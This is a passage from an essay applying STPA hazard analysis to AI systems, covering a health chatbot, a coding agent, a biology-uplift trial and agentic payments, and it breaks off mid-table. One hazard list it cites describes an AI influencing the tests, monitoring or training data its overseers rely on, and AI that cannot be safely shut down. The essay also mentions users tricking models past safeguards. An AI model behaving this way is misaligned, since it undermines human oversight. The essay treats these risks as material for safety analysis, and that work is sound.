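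The developer has one hazard for missed emergencies, but the department has two because it is also responsible for the nurses. The state agency could combine them, since a resident without help is in danger whatever the reason. The agency would do this to keep its list short, not because the boundary moved, and could list the department's two hazards as sub-hazards.

The last three rows contain hazards that appear only with a wider boundary. Widening the boundary alone can only split existing hazards, as the projection result showed, so the analysts must also have changed their assumptions. The developer had assumed that customers would keep conversations private. The department had assumed that clinics would have room for anyone the assistant sent, and that other counties would tell it about faults they found. Without the assumption about clinics, even correct advice to seek care can contribute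 to a dangerous state if too many people receive it.

### A part the deployer did not build

The US Department of Defense counts items that a program uses but did not develop as part of the system. These "non-developmental items" can be hardware, software or anything else, including commercial products and whatever the program receives "as is". When a contract calls for a hazard analysis of a system or subsystem, the contractor must include them, along with software that other companies wrote. The contractor must also treat people as components. Applied to the health assistant, these requirements would put the duty nurse inside the system boundary. They would also make the model part of the system rather than its environment, even though the health department can't retrain it.

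The same conclusion follows from Leveson and Thomas's advice to include in the system whatever its designers have some control over. The health department chose the model, decides what instructions it receives and which questions it may answer, and can replace it or switch it off. This is much more control than anyone has over the weather, though less than the developer has.

However, a military contractor gets help that a county health department usually doesn't. When another company writes a subsystem's software, the Department of Defense requires the contractor analyzing that subsystem to follow the other company's work and use the results of each phase. If the contractor finds a hazard that the developer needs to fix, it reports the hazard to the government's program manager, who can have the developer directed to act. A county that buys a commercial model has no manager with authority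 over both it and the developer. It can complain to the developer, but the developer may have thousands of other customers.

Under the military standard, a contract can also specify technical data on purchased items for the contractor to analyze. The closest equivalent for an AI model is its developer's published documentation, which describes the model in general, not how it answers this county's residents.

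The health department can still test what goes into the model and what comes out, as the standard's guidance suggests for non-developmental items. For example, it could write 200 questions about measles, agree on acceptable answers with its doctors, and run the questions through the assistant. It should repeat the test whenever the developer releases a new version, just as a military contractor has to update its analysis after the software changes. These tests can reveal a wrong answer without explaining it, but the department can stop the assistant from answering that kind of question without knowing the cause.

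The department therefore doesn't have to repair a model it puts inside the boundary, but it can't leave the model's errors off its hazard list just because another company made them.

### Where published analyses drew the line

Carlucci and colleagues drew their boundary around the whole company that develops and uses the coding agent. Their stakeholders are the developer and its executives. The company could lose intellectual property, the integrity of its ethical standards or safety policies, its reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal standing, or human control over its infrastructure and code. Their eight hazards, in shortened form, are:

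- The AI has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company uses the AI's output without effective independent checks.
- Only automated tools filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
- Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy.
- The AI is working on a problem beyond what the company has validated it for.
- The AI works faster than people can detect and stop a problem.
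- The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company relies on for safety.
- The company cannot safely shut the AI down or undo its work.

All eight depend on how the company uses, checks or restricts the model. An analyst who drew the boundary around the model alone would have had to leave them out or describe them very differently.

None of the six losses is death or injury, although the paper's definition of loss of control includes serious harm to society. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left these harms out because they regard society as a higher-level stakeholder, affected by the company's outputs. A leak of the company's secrets, for example, is a loss of intellectual property for the company but might mean uncontrolled proliferation for society. They argue that mixing the two levels would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce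 requirements anyone could act on. They acknowledge that the company's perspective "appears to understate the stakes", and assign loss of life and loss of human control over critical infrastructure to the higher level.

This can leave out harm to people outside the company, because every hazard must trace to a loss. Suppose the agent writes software for a hospital, and a flaw in it could injure patients. In this analysis the flaw matters only if it damages the company's reputation, revenue, legal standing or another of its listed interests. If the contract makes the hospital liable and nobody finds out what injured the patients, the company may lose nothing, and an analyst would have little reason to list the hazard.

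The argument also combines two separate choices, where to draw the boundary and which losses to count. In Leveson and Thomas's nuclear example, the deaths count as losses even though they happen outside the plant's boundary. Carlucci and colleagues could have kept the company as the system and counted public deaths as losses. The constraints would still have applied only to the company, so they could have stayed specific. The list of hazards might have grown to include, for instance, the company releasing software that nobody has checked for dangers to the people who depend on it.

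Barrett and colleagues include harm to outsiders in their example of an intelligence agency that searches chat messages for bomb plots. The losses they consider are severe injury and death among the public, and in one scenario they add harm to people affected by false alarms. Their scenario of an AI that refuses a dangerous command shows why the model's behaviour alone may not reveal a hazard. The command is to flag every conversation that contains a particular term, which would produce more false alarms than the staff can check. An AI that obeyed it would still get full marks on a test of whether the model follows instructions.

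Machine learning practitioners have also disagreed about where to draw the system boundary. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports how they responded to STPA. Some would have analyzed a company's internal processes, and others the interaction between people and the product. Some found it difficult to set meaningful boundaries at all, and asked how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological harm. The paper concludes that analysts need guidance on where to bound the system.

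For the health assistant, an analysis of internal processes might show that nobody at the department updates the guidance at weekends. An analysis of the interaction might show that residents don't notice the nurse button. Neither would be likely to show that the clinics are full. *From Silos to Systems* offers a guideline for applying STPA to both the development and the operation of an AI system, with three case studies, and reports that the method can detect sources of harm in each. An analyst can therefore cover both, but still has to decide how much of the surrounding society to include.

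### Testing the model or the whole service

One argument for analyzing the model alone is that the developer can test it before anyone uses it. Responsibility is also clear, because one company trained the model and can change it. If the developer corrects an error about measles, the correction can reach every product that uses the new version, so each county doesn't have to find the error for itself.

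The widest system may have no owner. The Department of Defense warns in its software guidance that ownership can be difficult to determine when separately developed systems work together. Analysts might then list a hazard, such as full clinics, that nobody has the authority to act on. A wider analysis also tends to be less detailed. Carlucci and colleagues kept theirs abstract because a full model of the company's review, monitoring and access controls would have been too dense for an exploratory study.

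The argument for a wider analysis is that harm arises in use, where a model's good results may not carry over. Suppose that residents send the health assistant 1,000 messages describing an emergency, and the model advises urgent care in 980 of them. The filter catches 15 of the 20 misses and displays the emergency number, so five residents get no warning. The other 980 see the nurse button. If 30% of them write at night, when no nurse is on duty, 294 wait for a reply that doesn't come.

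The developer's test would show a 98% success rate, even though 299 residents are in one of the product's hazardous states. A perfect model would raise that total to 300. All 1,000 residents would see the nurse button and 300 would wait at night, because the filter would no longer show any of them the emergency number. Displaying the emergency number on the page at night would reduce the total to the five residents whose emergencies both the model and the filter missed. After that change, a better model would help.

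These figures are invented, and in a real service the model might well be the weakest part. The department could find out only by testing the model and the service separately. Carlucci and colleagues similarly describe their approach as complementary to testing models. They say that model-level analysis would have produced none of their findings, because the findings concern the company's structure and how people work with the agent. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the kind of problem they found and did not run both analyses to compare them.

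### Analysts who start from the same sources

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that analysts could derive other hazards from the same public documents. Analysts must use judgement to identify losses, draw the boundary, decide what counts as a controller and group the loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues consider this normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to make such judgements auditable, not eliminate them.

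*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) also studies an agent working inside an AI company. It treats the company as the system and the internet as its environment, and lists 18 hazards, compared with Carlucci and colleagues' eight.

Two hazard lists may differ in length only because one analyst lists separately what another treats as a single broad hazard. A danger on one list that has no counterpart on the other matters more. A company could look for such dangers by having two teams analyze the same product separately. For each unmatched hazard, it could then check whether the other team worded it differently, excluded it on purpose or missed it.

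Comparing hazard lists is more important when different organisations draw the boundaries, because each may assume that the other is dealing with a danger. For the health assistant, the developer and the department could each write down what they assume about their environment, then check whether the organisation that could make each assumption true has a corresponding constraint.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Who could make it true | Do they have a matching constraint? |
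|---|---|---|---|
| The model receives current guidance | Developer | Health department | Yes, from the hazard of outdated advice |
| Someone responds when the model refers a resident to staff | Developer | Health department | Yes, from the five-minute limit for nurses |
| A new version of the model answers measles questions as well as the old one | Health department | Developer | No |
| Clinics have room for the people the assistant sends | Health department | Clinics and the state agency | Only if someone analyzes the widest system |

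The developer's list has nothing about new versions because each of its hazards describes what a single version does. The department could ask for a contract clause requiring notice before any change, or for permission to keep using the old version for a few months. A small customer may not get either, and would then have to rely on running its 200 questions often.

The department can't give the clinics more staff, but it could ask them each morning how many patients they can see. The assistant could then direct residents who need a clinic to one that has room, and the department could warn the state agency when they are all full.

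## When a user acts on an answer, is the user inside the system?

In the county health department's analysis, residents were part of the environment, outside the system boundary. But the department designs the page they read, so it has some control over what they do there, and an analyst could reasonably put them inside the boundary. Users who mean harm raise different problems, so in this example a parent whose daughter has a fever and a rash asks the department's assistant what to do. The loss is that someone in the household dies or falls seriously ill.

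### Three ways to model the parent

The analyst can treat the parent as part of the environment, as a controller inside the system, or as a process that the system influences.

| The parent is | Hazard | What the designers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the environment | The assistant recommends care at home without knowing whether the child is breathing normally | Change what the assistant asks, shows and declines to answer |
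| A controller | Someone in the household needs urgent care and nobody is arranging it | Also improve the information the parent has when she decides, and make help easier to reach |
| A process the system influences | A parent whose child needs urgent care leaves the page intending to stay at home | Also choose wording and reminders that make her more likely to go, and find out whether she went |

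If the parent is part of the environment, the worst case includes parents who leave out the most important symptom because they don't know it matters. The department's existing hazard, that a resident describes an emergency and sees neither the emergency number nor the nurse button, doesn't cover those parents. The table's version does, and its constraint requires the assistant to find out about the child's breathing before it recommends care at home. That version still doesn't cover a parent who receives good advice and misunderstands it.

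Treating the parent as a controller also covers that case, because the analyst then examines her decisions as well as the assistant's answers. But it brings into the system things the designers can barely affect, such as whether the parent has a car.

The third model depends on Leveson and Thomas's distinction between control and influence. A controller makes purposeful decisions to reach a goal, usually supervises what it controls, and often has authority over it. Pilots who declare an emergency make air traffic controllers respond but don't control them. By that standard, the assistant doesn't control the parent, who can ignore it. The health department comes closer, because it wants sick children to get care and designs the assistant for that purpose.

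The distinction may matter little for finding dangers. Leveson and Thomas write that if an analyst mistakes a command for feedback, the next step of the analysis will usually turn up the same problems. The distinction matters more for design. If the department judges the assistant by how many parents go to hospital, the assistant could raise that number by exaggerating the danger. The parent knows things the assistant doesn't, such as whether anyone could look after her other children, and she needs accurate information to weigh them. Modelling her as a controller leads the designers to consider whether her beliefs are true, not only whether she does what they want.

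### The control loop for advice

When the parent is the controller, her children and the rest of the household are the process she controls. Her process model is what she believes about how ill her daughter is, what measles can do, and how much the assistant knows. Her request to the assistant is a control action, and the answer is feedback that changes her beliefs. Depending on those beliefs, she gives her daughter medicine, drives to the hospital or goes back to bed. Watching her daughter gives her a second source of feedback.

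The assistant can't see the child, so the parent is also its only sensor, and she chooses what to type before she knows what is important. A doctor in the room could count the child's breaths while the parent talked about the rash.

Stoll (2020), in *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft*, analyzed a human controller in more detail, using an extension of STPA based on work by M. France and Thomas. For unsafe commands by the aircraft's safety pilot, Stoll tabulated the flaws in the pilot's mental model that could lie behind them. An analyst could do the same for the parent's requests. These four, one of each type, can all lead to the hazard that someone in the household needs urgent care and nobody is arranging it:

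- **Not given:** The parent does not ask again when her daughter, who was well enough to stay at home that morning, begins to struggle for breath.
- **Given:** The parent asks only how to bring down a fever when her daughter is also hard to wake.
- **Given too late:** The parent asks about protecting her unvaccinated son five days after his exposure to measles, when a vaccine would have had to follow within three days.
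- **Stopped too soon:** The parent leaves the conversation before the assistant has learned about her daughter's breathing, when her daughter is struggling for breath.

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, as a conversation does. In each entry, the context is the child's actual condition, not what the parent believes about it.

For the fourth entry, suppose the parent writes "My daughter has a rash and a fever, what should I do?" The assistant replies with two paragraphs about rest, fluids and keeping the child away from other people, then asks whether the child is having trouble breathing. On a phone, the question is below the visible part of the screen. The parent reads the first paragraph, concludes that the assistant has enough information to recommend staying at home, and closes the page. In STPA's terms, the parent is a controller who never received the feedback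 the system sent, so her process model was wrong.

Nothing failed in this scenario. The model's reply included the right question, the page displayed it, and the parent did what many people do with a long reply. The designers could fix the problem by showing the question alone, with buttons for the answer, and holding back advice about home care until she answers. Some parents may not be able to tell fast breathing from dangerous breathing, so the designers could also have them count breaths for a minute. But each extra step may make some people give up before they get any advice, and the department would have to test how many do.

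Inverting the fourth entry gives the constraint "the parent must not leave the conversation before the assistant has learned about her daughter's breathing", which nobody can enforce. The useful constraint is on the assistant, and is the same one the environment model produced. The control loop also shows why parents leave, so the designers know to move the question to the top.

### What happened when the public used the models

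The choice of boundary also affects what a test measures, and a randomised study allows a direct comparison. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (released in April 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such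 as the National Health Service's. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions, 60 times per scenario.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
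| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% | Below 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

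The first three rows show how much went wrong on each side of the control loop. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. This 26-percentage-point drop comes from the request side, including what participants left out and how the models interpreted what they wrote. On the feedback side, participants' own answers named a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the models did in those conversations. Better medical knowledge in the model would not directly fix either problem.

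Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. In the full data, they found two participants who had the same scenario, bleeding around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room. It told the other, who had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. An analyst who treated users as part of the environment could define the hazard as the model recommending rest for a severe headache without asking how it started.

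The gap between the models alone and the people using them is smaller for choosing a course of action. This decision matters most, because a patient can survive without knowing the name of an illness if they go to the right place for care. Tested without users, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, which would already have given a developer reason to hold them back. For Llama 3, the gap on this measure was not statistically significant.

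The results need not conflict with the projection argument, in which moving a boundary creates no new danger. A test that gives a model the whole scenario covers only users who report every relevant fact and then copy the answer. Testing with people reveals more dangers because it includes many more kinds of user.

An experiment with simulated patients supports this reading. The researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, which put a simulated user inside the boundary. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time, about as often as the models alone, and their success at naming conditions was unrelated to real people's. The aircraft analysts who assumed that pilots would respond correctly would likewise have learned little by simulating pilots who did. Exam questions also predicted people's performance poorly. In several cases a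 model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether their users would do better too. Participants were also acting. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and has more reason to describe it carefully, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type. The study can't show which effect is larger, but it is good evidence that a model's score alone is a poor estimate of how its users will fare.

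### Relying too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. The opposite error is rejecting advice that is right, and the same user can make both. In the study, the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

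When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, two seem to have treated the model as human-like, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately withheld information and later used it to check the model's suggestions, which is a sensible way to test an adviser but could also make the advice worse. The researchers did not plant wrong answers, so their figures can't show how often participants followed bad advice that they would otherwise have avoided. Measuring that would require giving some participants advice known to be wrong.

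Professional training may not solve the problem. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians compared with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. The physicians may have relied on it too little.

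A company that listed over-reliance as a hazard would probably tell people to trust the assistant less, which can backfire. Suppose 1,000 parents consult an assistant that is right 90% of the time, while parents who decide for themselves are right 40% of the time. The 40% is close to the study's result, in which 43% of all responses chose the right course of action.

- If every parent follows the advice, 100 make a wrong decision, all through over-reliance.
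- If a warning makes half of them ignore it, whether it is right or wrong, 50 follow wrong advice and 300 of the others decide wrongly by themselves, for a total of 350.

The warning has halved over-reliance but more than tripled wrong decisions. It would help if the assistant were right less than 40% of the time. A way for parents to tell good answers from bad ones would help in either case. For instance, an assistant could state which symptoms its advice depends on, so that a parent can notice that the advice assumes normal breathing. This is a reason to list over-reliance as a cause and keep the hazard as a household that needs care and isn't getting it.

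### Can an untrained person be a controller?

Unlike a pilot, the parent has no licence, salary, written procedures or regular simulator tests, and the department didn't choose her. She may be using the assistant for the first time, at two in the morning. In STPA, analysts assign each controller responsibilities, such as the flight crew's duty to monitor the braking and take over if it malfunctions. They could make the parent responsible for reporting all relevant symptoms, but she has not agreed to that and does not know which symptoms are relevant.

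This is a good reason not to rely on the parent, but a weaker reason for leaving her out of the diagram, because she will make decisions about the child whether or not the analyst draws her. Drawing her as a controller doesn't assume that she will decide well, just as drawing a pilot doesn't assume that the pilot will obey air traffic control.

A more troubling objection is that calling the parent a "controller" makes it easier to blame her. A developer facing a lawsuit could point to the line in the analysis about her stopping the conversation too soon.

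Leveson has long argued against this use of human error. She recalls that coupling accidents killed 16,000 American railroad workers between 1888 and 1894. Managers blamed the workers' own error and negligence, and claimed they could do nothing except tell workers to be more careful. Congress then required automatic couplers, so workers no longer had to step between the cars, and by 1896 the death rate had dropped by 35%. She also notes that investigators are more likely to blame an operator when they know less about an accident, and that people mostly report operators' actions that make things worse, so their successful interventions go uncounted.

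She concludes that behaviour is a product of its environment, and that reducing errors means changing that environment. Leveson's slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, describe human error as "a symptom of a system that needs to be redesigned". On this view, putting the parent in the diagram protects her, because the analyst has to explain why ending the conversation made sense to her. It made sense because of where a question appeared on her phone screen, which is the department's responsibility.

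The slides also deal with a defence that an AI company might use. Some people argued that design flaws could not have caused the 737 MAX crashes because other pilots had coped with the same flaws, and Leveson gives this as an example of how people deflect attention from the design. In Bean and colleagues' study, one participant with a kidney stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered it back to the right answer. This shows that a user could recover from the error, but it doesn't make the participants who failed to do so responsible for it.

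Leveson's reply is weaker for an open product, one that anybody can use for almost anything. An airline can change its pilots' training, schedules and procedures as well as the cockpit, but the health department can change only the page and the nurses' hours. If the parent stays at home because she fears the hospital bill, her decision may well be a symptom of a health service that needs redesigning, which the department cannot do.

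Leveson's account of how operators learn also fits ordinary users poorly. She writes that operators keep their mental models accurate by testing them against the real system, and occasionally have to cross the limits of safe behaviour to find out where they are. A nurse who uses a dosing assistant every day might learn which questions it handles badly, but a parent who asks about measles once may never find out whether the advice was right. A second parent who sends nearly the same message may also get a different answer.

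A general-purpose chatbot poses a further difficulty because nobody has defined its task. The department can list the ways a question about measles might go wrong, but the chatbot's developer can't do this for every subject its users might raise. Treating users as part of the environment is probably more workable for that developer, provided that studies with real people determine which user behaviour the environment includes.

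But an online product is easier to redesign than an aircraft. With suitable privacy protections, the department can read conversations to see where parents stop, move the breathing question in an afternoon, and compare the two versions the next week.

An analysis that ends with instructions to the user still risks blaming the user. To avoid this, an analyst can use the control loop to find out how parents go wrong, but write every constraint for the department or the developer. The analyst should record anything that still depends on the parent as an assumption to check. If the department assumes that nine in ten parents can answer the breathing question correctly, it could show 200 parents videos of sick children and count how many answer correctly.

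## Does the worst case include a user who means harm?

The parent in the previous section wanted her daughter to get better, so anything that helped her decide well also helped prevent the loss. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime wants the loss to happen, and clearer answers may only make the crime easier. Whether a hazard analysis has to cover such a person depends partly on its definition of an accident.

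### Deliberate harm in the definitions

The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event that results in "unintentional" death, injury, illness or damage, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to one. A crash that a saboteur causes is therefore not a mishap, and a weakness that a saboteur could exploit is a hazard only if it could also lead to an accident. Limiting the definition to unintentional harm makes sense for weapons, because otherwise a missile that killed its intended target would cause a mishap. The one exception is environmental harm, which counts even when it results from a planned event.

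The Department's 2023 amendment complicates this. The definition of civilian harm that Hales quotes covers deaths and damage resulting from military operations, which can occur even when an attack goes as planned. The Department also wanted safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a way to abort after launch. But Hales lists no change to the definition of a mishap.

Leveson's definitions have moved toward including deliberate harm. In 1995, as Ladkin quotes her, she defined an accident as an "undesired and unplanned" event. Leveson and Thomas's 2018 definition of a loss doesn't mention intent, so a theft of medical records counts as much as an accidental disclosure.

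Whether a definition of "accident" covers deliberate harm can depend on a single word. Fraunhofer's *Accident*, a wiki page of definitions, quotes a 2004 European directive that calls a railway accident an "unwanted or unintended" event. This covers a derailment caused by a vandal, because the derailment is unwanted. Another railway definition on the same page uses only "unintended", which would exclude it.

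ISO/IEC Guide 51 doesn't clearly include or exclude users who mean harm. It covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use the supplier didn't intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The usual examples are innocent, such as a child climbing on a chest of drawers. Fraud is also predictable, so the definition could cover it, but standards for safety equipment have mostly left intentional abuse to security engineers. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, does recommend analysing reasonably foreseeable threats from malicious or unauthorised acts.

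### How STPA treats an attacker

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, introduced STPA-Sec, a version of STPA for security. It begins with the vulnerable states an attacker would exploit and how to keep the system out of them, whereas security analysis often begins with who might attack and how. Analysts using STPA-Sec identify losses, hazards and unsafe control actions as they would for safety, and add deliberate acts only when they write the loss scenarios.

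The Stuxnet attack on industrial centrifuges fits this approach well. The control system registered the centrifuges as spinning more slowly than they were and commanded them to speed up when they were already at maximum speed. The hazard is that a centrifuge spins faster than it can withstand. A broken sensor could produce the same false reading, so intent affects only the loss scenario. A separate mechanical speed limit would help in either case, but intent still matters when engineers design that limit, because an attacker may look for a way around it.

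In that example, the attacker had to push the system into a state its designers never wanted. Some chatbot misuse is similar. If a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, the designers can treat the trick as a loss scenario and the forbidden reply as the hazard. But when a burglar asks how door locks work, the chatbot does its job by giving the same correct answer it would give a hobbyist, and the danger comes entirely from what the burglar intends to do.

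### Three limits on the worst case

If the worst case for a general-purpose model includes users of any skill and intent, almost every informative answer becomes a hazard, as happened with the dosing assistant. Analysts can narrow the worst case by leaving out hostile users, by specifying a plausible attacker, or by counting only what the model adds to what an attacker could already do without it.

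Suppose a general-purpose model can explain how door locks work, infer from public posts when a named person is usually home, and guide someone through laboratory work on a dangerous virus. Assume that users who mean no harm cause none, even in the laboratory.

| What the analyst counts | Explaining locks | Working out a person's routine | Laboratory guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any user | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard |
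| Only users who mean no harm | Not a hazard | Not a hazard | Not a hazard |
| Also a hostile person with no training or equipment | Hazard | Hazard | Not a hazard |
| Also a hostile group with trained staff and a laboratory | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard |
| Any user, but only what the model adds | Not a hazard | Depends on whether saving time counts | Depends on how much it helps |

Leaving out hostile users gives the shortest list of hazards and limits the analysis to behaviour that designers can study in ordinary people. This is reasonable if a separate security team covers deliberate misuse and the two teams compare their results, but otherwise nobody covers that misuse. Most of AILuminate's twelve categories concern activities that are usually illegal, so an analysis that left out hostile users would omit much of what that benchmark tests.

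Security engineers usually specify the skill, money, equipment and time of the attacker a design must stop. If that attacker has no laboratory, the laboratory guidance no longer counts as a hazard, but the explanation of locks still does, because an unskilled burglar can use it. Specifying the attacker therefore doesn't prevent ordinary information from counting as a hazard.

Like a judgement about control, the choice of attacker is open to abuse, since a company might choose one its safeguards can already stop. Choosing the most capable attacker doesn't solve this, because a simple design mistake may let in an unskilled attacker nobody considered. A model that teaches well can also make an attacker more skilled, so the analyst has to specify the skill the person had before using the model, or "novice" will stop describing the user who matters.

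### What the model adds

Counting only what a model adds is often called assessing its marginal risk. This limit changes Leveson's definition of a hazard, which doesn't consider what would have happened without the system. Under her definition, a release from a nuclear plant is a hazard even if another plant nearby could have poisoned the same city. The other two limits keep her definition and restrict the admissible environments.

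In the earlier notation, L is the set of pairs (s, e) that end in a loss. If 0 stands for the absence of the system, the additional test gives a smaller set of hazards:

H<sub>added</sub> = { s : (s, e) is in L and (0, e) is not in L, for some admissible e }

Explaining locks no longer counts as a hazard, because a burglar can find the same explanation in a library. But the formula is still very strict, because the model's help is a hazard if even one hostile person in the world would fail without it and succeed with it. In practice, people who use marginal risk care about how much more likely success becomes, so they are again considering the likelihoods that Leveson left out of hazard identification.

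Using the models already available as the baseline can also hide a growing risk. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but after ten models the chance is 2.6 times what it was. If several companies release equally capable models together, each can say that its own adds nothing. Comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year avoids this, although it becomes harder each year to find people who work only with those tools.

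### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what models add by comparing people who had them with people who didn't. The study took place in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques involved. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally screen conversations.

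All participants first received four hours of training in using language models. They then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave them a goal for each task, a stocked laboratory and safety training, but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

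Hong and colleagues planned the trial around success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, a ratio of 2.1. That ratio falls inside the interval, so the trial didn't rule out a relative effect as large as the one it was designed to detect. The tasks were much harder than they had expected, and too few people in either group succeeded to give a precise estimate.

The researchers therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that people with models are about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also favored the group with models. In the cell culture task, 69% of participants with models succeeded against 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and those with models finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21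 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

The models frequently produced wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

The trial most plausibly shows that these models gave these participants a modest benefit on average. One minor concern is that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members would gain from a finding of small effect, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The concern is minor because Hong and colleagues registered the main measure in advance and report that funders had no authority over the design.

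The trial is much weaker evidence about the worst case. An average over 77 people can hide a few who benefit greatly, and those few matter most in a worst-case analysis. The researchers found no subgroup that benefited much more than the others, but only cell culture had enough successes for them to check. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

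The results also can't be carried over to later models. GPT-5 became available to participants only in the last weeks of the trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. Newer models may make fewer errors with genetic sequences, and people may have become better at using the models. Hong and colleagues also mention specialised biology systems and tools that automate laboratory work, which their participants didn't have.

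The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied a laboratory and materials, which a hostile novice would have to obtain, and tested each task separately rather than as part of a complete project. But a hostile group could work together, and for longer than eight weeks. The researchers also paid participants to attend, so the trial can't show whether access to a model makes more people try.

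That last gap could matter more than the success rate. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 hostile novices a year attempt something that one in 10,000 would achieve unaided. On average, one would succeed every ten years. If models multiply each person's chance by 1.4, one would succeed about every seven years. If models also lead twice as many people to try, one would succeed about every three and a half years. A trial like this one could measure only the increase in each person's chance.

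### Developers' thresholds

When AI companies decide which models need stronger safeguards, they consider how much a model would help an attacker compared with what the attacker could do without it. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The company has a separate threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar threshold for novices, and specifies that the help must be meaningful compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

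Hong and colleagues' participants resemble the novices described in these thresholds, so their trial is relevant evidence, at least for mid-2025 models. It can't settle whether a model crosses either threshold, because "significantly" and "meaningful" aren't defined numerically. Companies could disagree about whether a 1.4-fold increase in success is enough.

Under the sorting test used earlier, both thresholds describe capabilities, since a model could have the ability without giving hostile novices access to it. An analyst who drew the boundary around the company could turn them into a hazard:

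- Hazard: Members of the public can get help from the company's model that raises a novice's chance of making a known biological weapon above a stated limit. [loss of life]
- Constraint: The company must keep such help out of the public's reach.

This version of the constraint lets the company keep the capability for vetted scientists, but a safeguard that users can easily bypass would violate it. The company still has to choose the limit, the baseline year and what counts as a novice, and record all three as assumptions.

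Checking the constraint directly would require a trial like Hong and colleagues', but with the safeguards switched on and participants trying to get past them. Their report appeared six months after the trial ended, so repeating such a trial before every release would take too long. A shorter trial could measure how far novices get through the procedure, which Hong and colleagues also measured and found more sensitive than counting the few people who finish.

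## What changes when the model acts instead of advising?

In most of the examples so far, the harm depends on what a person does with the model's output. A novice has to do the laboratory work, and a parent has to decide whether to drive to the hospital. An agent can do part or all of that person's work, which makes that work something its designers have to consider. Paying a supplier's invoice illustrates this change well because a company can hand over the task one piece at a time.

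### One invoice, four designs

A chain of bakeries owes its flour supplier $4,800. It could use a language model in four ways:

- The model drafts advice. It writes a note with the amount, the account number and the due date. A clerk types these into the bank's website and sends the money.
- The model proposes a payment. It fills in the bank's form, and the clerk approves or rejects it.
- The model pays unless stopped. It schedules the payment, which leaves two hours later if the clerk hasn't cancelled it.
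- The model pays alone. The money leaves at once, and the clerk sees the payment on the monthly statement.

The losses are the same in every design. Either the bakery loses money it can't recover, or the supplier stops delivering because nobody paid. In the table, the system is the product (the model and the software around it), and the clerk is part of the environment.

| Design | What moves from the clerk to the product | Hazard the analyst can write |
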